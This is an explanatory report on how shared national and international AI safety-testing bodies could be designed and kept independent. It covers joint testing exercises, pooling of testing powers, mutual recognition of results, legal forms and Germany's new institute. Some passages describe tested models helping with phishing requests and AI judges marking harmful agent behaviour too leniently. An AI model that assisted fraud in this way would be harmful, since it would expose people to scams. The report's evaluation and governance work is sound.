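# The design and independence of shared national AI safety-testing bodies

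## What a shared testing body is and which ones exist

A shared AI safety-testing body is an organisation that two or more public authorities set up to test artificial intelligence (AI) models on behalf of all of them. Its founders may be regulators in one country, such as those that oversee banks and medicines, or the governments of several countries. The same model may answer a bank's customers and a hospital's patients, and its developer (the company that builds it) often sells it in dozens of countries. Founders share testing mostly because, if they tested alone, they would repeat each other's work and compete for the same few people who know how to do it.

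Banking supervisors, medicines regulators and nuclear inspectors have had joint bodies for decades. Such bodies are rare in AI, and most of what governments call joint testing is looser cooperation between national institutes. It can be hard for a shared body to act independently of its founders, for example by publishing a bad result about a model that one of them has just approved. Its independence depends a good deal on who controls which part of a test.

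### How an AI safety test works

A tester might want to know whether a model will help a fraudster write phishing messages in Kiswahili to trick people into handing over passwords. In a similar real case, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international exercise in 2025 (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

The tester first needs a way to use the model. For a commercial model this is usually an API, a connection over which the tester's computer sends questions to the developer's servers and gets answers. What a tester may do with a model is called model access, and asking questions and getting answers is the most limited level. Some tests require access to the model's internal workings, or to a version that the developer has not yet released. None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined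 documented either kind of access to proprietary models, so the projects' evidence came after the developers had already decided to release.

The tester then writes the tasks, such as 200 requests for phishing messages, or borrows a benchmark, which is a ready-made set of tasks. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) passes on advice from its French counterpart, INESIA, to settle first which decision the result will inform and to start with light tests to see whether anything deserves a longer look. Next, the tester has to try different instructions and settings to bring out the model's real performance, which evaluators call elicitation. A tester who gives up after one blunt request will make the model seem safer than it would be in the hands of a patient fraudster.

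Scoring involves a good deal of judgement. A fixed rule, a second AI model or a human reader can mark the answers, and many tests combine them. Suppose the model plainly helps with 12 of the 200 requests. The failure rate is 6%, though with so few requests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. Suppose that in another 10 cases the model attaches a warning and then writes half the message anyway. (Models answering in Kiswahili did something like this in an earlier joint exercise.) If the tester counts those as failures too, the reported rate nearly doubles to 11%, without anyone falsifying anything.

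Finally, the tester writes a report on the test's purpose, method and limits. In a paper that AISI describes, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details such as test questions on biological weapons or tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Publishing those details could help attackers, and it could spoil the test, since a model may later be trained on the questions.

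Testing authority is the legal power to choose, demand, run, judge and publish such tests. Often one organisation has this authority and another has the skill to test well.

### Who gives orders, who tests, and who pays

A regulator can give developers orders. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. AI safety institutes are government-backed organisations that test advanced models, and most of them cannot give such orders. The UK institute has strong technical staff, but it gets unreleased models because developers agree to provide them. New York has also put its testers outside the regulator's office. *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026) reports that the state's new research centre, on a public university campus, has a remit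 to test frontier systems (the most capable models of the day) independently.

An outside evaluator, meaning a company or non-profit that a developer hires to test a model, is in a weaker position still, because the contract may determine how much time it gets, what it can examine and whether it can publish. Adan and colleagues use AEF-1, an existing standard for such work, whose minimum conditions are enough technical access, computing power and time, and the freedom to decide on scope, methods and how to present results. None of the eight evaluations with African involvement that they could check against AEF-1 documented all of these conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

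Confusing these roles causes problems. An institute can find that a model is dangerous but have no power to keep it off the market. A regulator that does its own testing may be reviewing its own earlier approvals. When a government announces "independent evaluation", it may mean testing by a publicly funded institute or by a contractor paid by the developer.

### Pooling, delegation, autonomy, independence

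One country's banking, medicines and telecoms regulators could set up a testing body together. If the three heads vote each year on which models it tests, they are pooling that power, because each keeps a say but cannot decide alone. If they leave the choice to the body's director and have no vote on it, they have delegated the power.

Autonomy is the body's ability to act without asking permission. It has decision-making autonomy if its director doesn't need the medicines regulator's approval to publish a finding that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses. It has financial autonomy if, for example, it controls a five-year budget that no single regulator can cut off partway through.

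Independence is broader than either, and it can be formal or actual. Formal independence is what the law, the statutes and the contracts provide. Actual independence is how the body behaves, especially when a founder would prefer it to act differently. Suppose the statute lets the director publish the finding about doses, but the director delays the report until the following year because it would embarrass the medicines regulator, which approved that chatbot in the spring. The body is formally independent but, at least on this occasion, not actually independent.

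The joint exercises show another way to lose independence, and it has little to do with votes. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority (control over what testers test, by what method and how they score it) from infrastructure authority (control over the computing power, data, money and model access a test runs on). Kenya's institute gained some design authority. Its staff contributed new fraud tasks in 2025 and are credited as co-authors of the report. But the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments, and no published record shows Kenya running a model. Canada, a rich country, also has no documented model run in any exercise, so poverty does not explain the whole pattern. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a different role.

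In the twelve African projects in the same study, control over design alone never brought more than partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level, and both also controlled their infrastructure. This evidence is limited because there are few cases and, as the study acknowledges, its definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, a body can write every question in a test and depend on whoever owns the computers.

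One definition of independent evaluation requires freedom from undue influence by developers and by whoever provides the infrastructure. This is a little too narrow for a shared body, because a founder that supplies no computers can still pressure the body through its vote or its say over who becomes director.

### Four degrees of sharing

A testing body shared by several countries is harder to set up than one shared by regulators within a single country. Within one country, parliament can create the body by statute, one treasury can fund it, and the courts can settle disputes over its powers. Governments of different countries have to agree among themselves, and any of them can usually withdraw. A developer's duty to hand over a model also generally extends only as far as the law that imposes it. But a cross-border body is not obviously less independent once it exists. Regulators in one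 country may all answer to the same government and push for the same things, whereas several governments will often disagree, which gives the director some freedom to make decisions.

Within a state or across borders, authorities can share testing to four degrees.

| Degree | What the authorities share | Who controls the tests | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of information | Findings, methods, visiting staff | Each authority controls its own | The UK–Australia memorandum on AI security |
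| 2. Joint exercise | One agreed test, for a limited time | The participants, in practice mostly the leads | The three exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes |
| 3. Institute run by its founders' own staff | A standing organisation and a work programme | The founders, through their employees | INESIA in France |
| 4. Separate body with powers of its own | The legal power to demand and run tests | The body | None for AI across borders, apart from the special case of the EU; in the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency |

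The first degree is common. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes a typical deal, in which the two countries' institutes share what they learn about AI capabilities, do joint research and exchange staff. None of the reported terms gives either institute a say over the other's tests. The UK institute has similar agreements with several other countries.

Joint exercises require more of the participants, because they have to agree on one method. A country can have the agreements without the exercises, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on the two separately. It counts any multinational exercise with AI scenarios, not only joint model tests. The joint model tests that Adan and colleagues list are a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February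 2025, and one on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in July 2025. They looked for a later published exercise and found none.

INESIA stands for the third degree, since existing French public bodies do its work with their own people.

The fourth degree matters most for independence, and by December 2026 no group of national regulators had built such a body for AI. The EU comes nearest. Its AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models under a law that covers 27 countries, and the Commission has the power to demand access. But the AI Office is a department of the Commission and is itself the regulator, and national regulators did not found it to test on their behalf. Somebody designing a shared body can learn from the AI Office's powers, but not much about how to keep a tester independent of its founders.

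Cross-border AI testing has reached the second degree, but has arguably slipped back towards the first since mid-2025. Since then, the national institutes' joint publications have mostly been guidance.

### The international network

Cooperation between institutes goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments and ten leading AI companies discussed testing the next generation of models at a session on 2 November 2023. The UK launched its own institute the same day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, records that governments would "plan to" share evaluation results, where they could do so safely, with countries where the model would be in use, and would work towards shared testing methods. The wording is tentative throughout, and the statement leaves each government to arrange outside testing of models developed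 within its borders.

In November 2024, the institutes formed a network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy took part in the testing session at Bletchley but are not members. Kenya is a member, although it is not listed in the chair's statement as a participant in that session.

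The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. Other bodies have also dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute had already replaced it with "security", and MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that the US standards agency's AI Safety Institute Consortium is now the NIST AI Consortium. Names are limited evidence of what a body does, but measurement and science is a narrower job than deciding whether a model is safe enough, which the network has never had the power to do.

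Its work in 2026 fits the new name. Early in the year, members published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. They met again in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and finished their first best-practice guidance, which AISI presents as help for third-party evaluators. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, elicitation, the settings and scoring rules that make two tests comparable, and keeping logs. Guidance on AI agents is to follow. Shared guidance is useful because two institutes that use different settings and scoring rules can report quite different failure rates for the same model, as the phishing example suggests. The guidance does not give any member a right to another member's models or results.

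Proposals for a firmer arrangement have existed for some time. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggested joint funding to help the network set up a secretariat and support members with fewer resources. A secretariat would at least give the network permanent staff who worked for it as a whole, which a member government acting as coordinator does not provide, however fairly it behaves.

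### The September 2026 call

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the United Nations in New York. The full text, published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), carries 22 names: the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced developers, did not sign, and neither did Britain or France (Hindustan Times, 2026).

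The signatories ask companies to develop open safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

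"Mandatory" is an odd word here because the request is addressed to companies. A company can require its own staff to test and drop the rule a quarter later. Only a lawmaker can bind the company, and no signatory promises in the text to pass such a law. The call describes the institution only as something to explore. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea. But the atomic agency sends its own inspectors into nuclear sites, while an institution that "enables" verification might only write the rules by which others check. Hindustan Times reported that the call is not binding and creates no UN agency, thresholds or global testing regime.

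Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the EU and the US could already hold developers to account by enforcing existing laws. He is probably right about how long it would take, but the objection has less force against a body set up by a few willing regulators, who don't need a worldwide agreement to start.

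### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a second text. The French presidency published it as the "Paris Call for AI safety and security", and the Dutch government as the "Paris Declaration". The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states, four civil-society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, as Sakana AI had dropped off without explanation. The French and Dutch versions also include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian one doesn't.

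This time companies signed, so the text contains promises by developers. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They promise less on outside testing. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that currently allows no outside testing could honestly sign that.

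The governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. With the other signatories, they also commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and creating a public repository for them. The signatories recognise that the NAAIMES network can help make results comparable, but they give it no new powers or funding. They will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Safety standards remain the responsibility of "competent national authorities", under their oversight, so testing authority does not change hands.

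*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. The text sets no shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

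For shared testing, the promise to publish findings in a standard format is probably the most valuable part of the text. If the signatories keep it, an institute in Norway could compare a British result with its own and see why the two differ, though it still could not demand access to the model.

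## Deciding which testing powers to pool

Testing authority consists of seven powers: choosing the model, demanding access to it, setting the method, running the test, judging the result, publishing it and ordering a remedy. Founders can give some of these powers to a shared body and keep the rest. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration did this to a limited extent when they promised a common evaluation framework but left safety standards with national authorities. Sharing probably helps most with setting the method and least with ordering a remedy.

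### Choosing the models and getting access

If four regulators draw up separate lists of models to test, all four will probably include the most popular chatbot, and none may test the obscure model that processes half the country's insurance claims. A joint list shows which models no one plans to test. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar arrangement for the UK institute and the EU's AI Office, which could agree in advance on who evaluates which systems.

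Founders have different priorities, so some may repeatedly lose joint votes on which models to test. A medicines regulator that wants a symptom checker tested, and loses the vote three years running, has given up a power and got nothing in return. Joint votes also let founders trade favours, each agreeing not to pick a model that another has just approved. One way to avoid both problems is to let every founder add a model to the test list and let none remove one.

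The international network's three joint exercises give little guidance on which testing powers to pool, because their choices were easy. The institutes mostly tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) names the two models in the second exercise but does not match them to their safety scores. In the third exercise the institutes named no models at all, so no government had to endorse a bad result about a particular company's product.

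Whether to pool access to models is harder to decide. If founders ask for access together, the developer sets up one secure connection and cannot give a fuller version of the model to the regulator it likes best. But more recipients mean more chances of a leak. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by how risky it is to share across the network and puts access to unreleased models in the most sensitive group, along with pre-release test results. A company that fears a leak may stop cooperating with an institute that has no power to compel it.

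That argument is about a loose network of ten members. Giving four regulators separate access to an unreleased model is not obviously safer than giving access to one shared body with a dozen vetted staff. However, the power to compel access comes from each founder's own law, so a founder may have to demand access even when the shared body does the testing.

### Setting the method, running the test and judging the result

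The best evidence for a common method comes from the 2024 pilot, in which all three lead institutes tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B. On a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, the UK's was 94.8% and the US's was 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams met weekly, exchanged code and logs, and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the model's final answer and how much they let the model write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

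On the same reading-comprehension test, the same model scored 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US, largely because the American team had spent longer refining its instructions to the model. None of these scores is wrong. The teams had made different decisions about how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the US. Founders who want to rely on one another's results have to agree on that level of effort beforehand.

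A common method also saves time. In the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, in February 2025, members agreed at the start on the instructions to give the model and used the same software tool to read the results. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster than in the pilot.

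The drawback of pooling is that everyone then makes the same mistakes. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" and thinks some duplication is healthy in a young field. The pilot supports this, since Singapore might well have reported 89.9% if it had tested alone. In the third exercise, in July 2025, the common method asked a second AI model, acting as judge, to identify the type of task and then mark the answer. The French team pointed out that the testers already knew the type of task, so it wrote and tried instructions that left out that step. A founder with no method of its own would be less likely to spot such problems.

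The case for sharing the running of tests is mostly practical, because it takes only one team, one set of computers and one contract with each developer. The founders still need some ability to run tests at home, or they cannot tell when the shared body has got something wrong. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia checked the results on a small scale by rerunning the Japanese and Mandarin parts on their own set-ups to see whether the results changed.

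Judging a result involves two decisions, which should probably go to different people. The first is whether each answer counts as a failure. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers in the third exercise could not always agree on this. One task raised the question of whether an AI agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Countries with different privacy laws could reasonably answer differently, so founders need to go through such cases before the test and record any differences that remain.

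After testing, someone has to decide whether a model's failure rate is acceptable. Thurnherr suggests that each jurisdiction may rightly want to set its own risk thresholds, while the likelihood of a harmful event is a matter for shared evidence. A shared body would report, for example, that a model helped with 12 of 200 phishing requests. A banking supervisor might find that rate unacceptable in a customer-service chatbot, while a telecoms regulator might accept it in a tool that only engineers can use.

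### Publishing the result and ordering a remedy

A founder has more reason to interfere with publication than with any other step. If each founder decides for itself what to release, one that approved a model can withhold the test results. Giving the decision to the shared body removes that option. However, test reports can contain trade secrets or information useful to attackers, and a founder may be preparing a case against the developer when the report is due. These are reasons to withhold some details or delay publication by a few weeks, but they hardly justify giving a founder a permanent veto.

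A remedy order requires a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw its model. If governments pooled the power to issue these orders, a dangerous model would not stay on sale in the country with the slowest regulator. Founding governments usually keep the power anyway, partly because the law often limits how far they can hand it over. The decision also depends on more than the test result. If hospitals already rely on a model, withdrawing it overnight may do more harm than the fault, and the official who weighs those harms has to answer to a parliament and the courts.

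Regulators can also choose different remedies after the same test without being inconsistent. A financial regulator might ban a model from giving loan advice while a medicines regulator lets it keep summarising patient leaflets. A tester that also ordered remedies would have its own decisions to defend, which could make it reluctant to find later that it had been wrong.

The EU's AI Office can both evaluate models and investigate infringements, as Thurnherr and colleagues note. But it acts under a single law, whereas four founders with separate laws would have to create that power before they could share it.

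### Who did what in the joint exercises

Adan and colleagues tried to establish which institutes had held which of these powers in practice. Their November 2026 study covers the ten members of the international network and its three published exercises. The United States did not take part in the third, so there are 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it took part in.

For each record, three researchers coded whether the institute led the design, contributed something new to it (such as tasks, tools or measures), or only translated, marked and analysed. They coded separately whether it ran the main tests, ran tests of its own, or had no documented model run, and whether it used the models directly or worked on results from a lead institute. They settled differences in coding by discussion and also graded the evidence for each record.

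Seven of the 29 records are blank, because the pilot's report names only its three leads. The other 22 break down as follows.

| Institute | Pilot (November 2024) | Second exercise (February 2025) | Third exercise (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
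| United States | Led and ran models | Translated, marked or analysed | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not named | Led and ran models | Translated, marked or analysed |
| Australia | Not named | Added to the design and ran models | Added to the design and ran models |
| France | Not named | Added to the design, no model run | Added to the design and ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Translated, marked or analysed | Added to the design and ran models |
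| EU AI Office | Not named | Translated, marked or analysed | Ran models, added nothing to the design |
| Kenya | Not named | Translated, marked or analysed | Added to the design, no model run |
| Canada | Not named | Translated, marked or analysed | Translated, marked or analysed |

An institute led on eight occasions and ran models each time. Of the 14 records in which an institute took part without leading, only five include a model run. The EU AI Office is the exception because it ran tests in the third exercise but has no recorded part in designing them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

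Kenya and Canada are the only two members with no documented model run. Canada translated or checked the Cantonese and Farsi material, marked the answers, wrote the analyses for those languages and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. Kenya did similar work for Kiswahili and also wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise. It was one of four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of that exercise without leading it, and the only one of the four that did not run models. Singapore ran and scored Kenya's tasks, and no published document gives Kenya a right to run them again.

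The same thing could happen inside a shared testing body. If one founder supplied the platform and wrote the marking guide, it would decide much of the method whatever the voting rules were. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped to build. These conditions seem manageable for a group of four regulators.

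In the third exercise, two AI judges marked the agents' behaviour and human reviewers marked it again. The scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where the judges disagreed with the humans most often. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% for one judge, or about 36 of the 156 tasks in each language, and 28% for the other. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin.

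Adan and colleagues point out that the instruments worked worst for people with little or no control over them, since most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live in India, which is not a member. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the poor results. A simpler explanation is that AI models have seen far less text in these languages, and one judge officially supported only English. The second exercise also fits the pattern badly, because Japan co-led it, yet its AI judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases, against 15.0% for Telugu).

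The damage was limited because Seah and colleagues calculated the published pass rates from the human marks. A shared body that relied on AI judges to save money would lose that protection and would probably report models as safer than they are. To find out how large the error was in Kiswahili, someone would have to pay a Kiswahili speaker to check.

All this rests on published documents, which leave some questions open. Reports may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's, so "no documented model run" does not mean that Kenya or Canada ran no models, or that anyone refused them. The terms on which institutes got access are mostly unpublished. Adan and colleagues plan interviews with participants, which could answer some of these questions.

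Countries' roles can change. South Korea only translated, marked and analysed in the second exercise but ran its own variations in the third. In June 2026 it published a joint test with Singapore, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), in which agents handled sensitive information during 12 routine office tasks, such as taking on a new employee. The two institutes ran it partly to exchange expertise.

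### Accepting each other's results

Countries can also avoid duplicate tests without a shared testing body. Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own testers and agrees to accept the others' results. European medicines authorities have done this for decades with vaccines and with medicines made from human blood.

Suppose a company wants to sell a batch of measles vaccine in Belgium, Austria and Portugal. EU law allows each country to require an official test of every batch before sale, but does not oblige it to. Under the *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024), the company sends samples and its production records to one official medicines control laboratory, say the Belgian one, which has 60 days to check both. If the batch passes, the laboratory issues a certificate. The company sends copies to the authorities in all the countries where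 it wants to sell, and can start selling in each one unless the authority there objects within seven working days. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), part of the Council of Europe, issues the procedure and acts as the laboratories' secretariat.

Once a batch of medicine has been tested within the EU network, Austria and Portugal may not test it again before sale or demand more paperwork about it, but they may test it once it is on the market. Each country also decides for itself whether to prohibit supply of a medicine, and must inform the European Medicines Agency at once if it does. Milne (2025), in *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*, sums up the system as one batch, one test and one certificate. The network encourages the use of at least two laboratories for each product, so that one can take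 over if the other drops out.

The countries share a testing method. Experts from several laboratories write a guideline for each type of product, and all the network's members must approve it, according to the EDQM's *Human Biologicals (OCABR)*. If a batch fails, the laboratory confidentially notifies the other authorities. Some companies arrange for the official tests to run alongside their own, and may withdraw a failing batch before the procedure ends. The laboratory must report that too, because the company could otherwise take the same batch to another laboratory.

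An AI version would need a similar rule. Without one, a developer could go from institute to institute until one found nothing wrong.

Recognition would be harder to arrange for AI, mainly because a vaccine batch has to meet a written specification that all the countries accept, and no such specification exists for a chatbot. The pilot showed how far three competent institutes could diverge without one. A vaccine batch is also the same in Lisbon and Vienna, but a model may refuse a dangerous request in German and answer it in Portuguese, so a certificate based on German tests would be of little use in Portugal. Developers also update their models, so the founders would have to agree on how big a change cancels a certificate.

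Mutual recognition also requires several capable testers. When Thurnherr and colleagues listed it among the options for Britain and the EU in March 2025, the UK institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations, so only the EU would have been accepting the other's results. The AI Office has run tests since then. But for a country whose institute has staff and a mandate but no computing power of its own, as appears from the public record to be the case in Kenya, recognition would mostly mean accepting other people's results.

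The two models have different weak points on independence. Under recognition, no group of founders can vote to soften a finding, but each laboratory answers to one national government, which may want its own manufacturers to do well. The main check is that any other country can test the product after release and embarrass the first country. For AI, this check works only if the second country can access the same version of the model.

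Recognition also depends on membership. GMP Compliance's *Brexit* explains that once Britain had left, companies could not use British batch certificates to release batches in the EU, even if the certificates were issued before the withdrawal date. Non-members can gain recognition by agreement, as Switzerland has for vaccines and blood products and Israel has for vaccines. The wider laboratory network admits associates from further away, but joining it does not confer recognition of batch certificates. In September 2026 the EDQM announced that Singapore's associate membership would extend to its national biologics laboratory, which had passed a joint audit.

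### The consortium proposed in 2023

An early plan for sharing AI tests across borders came from Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023). *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* proposed a body made up of AI developers and outside evaluators, with no regulators among its founders. They listed only six outside organisations then testing frontier models for large-scale risks. They worried that there were too few kinds of evaluator, that evaluators might compete by lowering their standards, and that effort was misdirected for lack of coordination. The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, assign them to suitable evaluators and accredit those evaluators. The plan started with feedback and workshops, followed by a final proposal and a search for funding.

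Governments took a different approach with their institutes and the international network, which has only public members. The network covers common methods, as the plan proposed, but leaves out accreditation and the allocation of tests. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members also changed the network's mandate when they renamed it. Meanwhile, the AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators.

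The proposal is still relevant to a designer because of its proposed membership. A consortium with developers as members would get access to models more easily, but would then have to prove its independence from the companies whose models it tested. A body founded by regulators has less of that problem but more difficulty showing that it is independent of its founders.

### What pooling saves

In a hypothetical case, four regulators each test the same ten models every year at €200,000 per test, spending €8 million in total. A shared programme that tested each model once would cost €2 million, so pooling would save money if coordination cost less than €6 million a year.

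If the shared programme also employs six coordinators at €120,000 each and spends another €480,000 on meetings, legal work and secure storage, running it adds €1.2 million. The total is then €3.2 million, and the founders save €4.8 million between them.

Pooling saves money only while coordination costs less than the duplicate tests it removes. Here that limit is €6 million a year, or €1.5 million for each founder. In general, the limit is the number of regulators minus one, multiplied by the number of models they have in common and the cost of a test. It falls quickly when the assumptions change.

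| Situation | Separate tests | Shared programme, before coordination | Coordination cost at which pooling stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four regulators, ten models in common | €8 million | €2 million | €6 million |
| The same, but each regulator also runs a €50,000 check on every model | €8 million | €4 million | €4 million |
| Two regulators, ten models in common | €4 million | €2 million | €2 million |
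| Four regulators, only three of each one's ten models in common | €8 million | €6.2 million | €1.8 million |

The last row is the main concern, because a banking supervisor and a medicines regulator may both say that they test AI models but have only three models in common. Coordination at €1.2 million would still save the four regulators €600,000 between them, but one badly run computing contract would wipe out that saving. Before founders discuss voting rights, they should compare their lists of models and their testing methods, because two regulators that need different tests of the same model have much less to share.

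The sum supports avoiding duplicate tests, which regulators can also do by recognising each other's results. If two of the four regulators tested three models each and the other two tested two each, they would also spend €2 million, and probably less on coordination because they would not need a new organisation. They would still have to agree on a method and trust one another.

Some duplication is worth paying for. The founders could spend €600,000 of the €4.8 million saved on having a second team repeat the tests on three of the ten models. This kind of repetition exposed the faulty score in the 2024 pilot.

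## Choosing a legal form and transferring the powers

Once founders have decided which testing powers to share, they need an organisation that can hold them. Its legal form determines matters such as who signs the contract with the developer, who employs the testers, and who pays if a tester leaks an unreleased model. It also determines who can close the organisation, which will matter when it publishes something a founder dislikes.

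A legal form alone gives the body no power over developers. A registered company can hire people and rent computers, but it cannot order a developer to hand over a model unless a law gives it that power. Founders therefore have to transfer powers to the body as a separate step from creating it.

### Six legal forms

A body has legal personality if the law lets it own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. The first two forms in the table usually lack it.

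| Form | Who sues and gets sued | Who hires | Who holds the money | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Each founder | Each founder | Each founder | Any founder, usually by giving notice |
| Institute run by its founders' staff | The founders, or the state they belong to | The founders, who lend people to it | The founders | The ministers who set it up |
| State-owned company | The company | The company | The company | Its shareholders, by vote |
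| Agency created by statute | Usually the agency | The agency, often under public pay rules | The agency, within a public budget | The legislature |
| Treaty body | The body, though it usually has immunity in national courts | The body | The body | The member governments, under the treaty's own rules |
| European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) | The consortium | The consortium | The consortium | Its member states, with the European Commission approving important changes |

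If a tester loses a laptop containing a copy of an unreleased model, the developer's route to compensation depends on the testing body's legal form. Under a memorandum, or in an institute that borrows its founders' staff, the developer has to pursue the government that employed the tester, which can pay a large claim. A company is liable only up to the value of its own assets, and a German limited liability company (GmbH) can start with €25,000 of capital, so a careful developer would ask for insurance or a state guarantee before sharing a model. With a treaty body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the developer would probably have to rely on whatever arbitration clause it had negotiated.

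The last column matters most for independence. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and shifted its mission towards national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Because the institute sat inside a government department, the administration could do this without a new act of Congress.

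Shareholders of a company have nearly as much freedom. Under German company law, they can give the managing director instructions, dismiss the director at any time, and dissolve the company with three quarters of the votes cast. If four governments held equal shares, any three of them could close the body. The governments could adopt stricter rules, such as requiring all four votes for dissolution or allowing the director's dismissal only for serious cause, but only by writing them into the articles of association.

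Setting up a statutory agency, correcting a mistake in its powers or abolishing it takes a public debate and a vote in parliament. A treaty body is even harder for one government to alter. Amendments to the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute take effect once two thirds of its members have accepted them, and a government that dislikes the result can withdraw but cannot shut the agency down. Governments that want a testing body within a year will therefore probably start with one of the looser forms, as Germany has done.

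### Germany's institute inside two regulators

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to set up an AI safety and security institute. The decision followed a debate in Germany about Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that had found security holes in widely used software, some of them decades old. The federal government had no access to the model at first, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. The council chose to start with a "virtual" institution that would use the structures and skills of two existing authorities, and to find a site later.

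The two authorities are the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecoms and energy networks. The digital and interior ministries jointly announced the start of work in Berlin on 31 August, dpa-AFX reported. They named the institute AISI Deutschland, with the "S" standing for both security and safety. Its tasks are to assess the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, strengthen the country's resilience, advise the government and work with foreign partners towards common standards.

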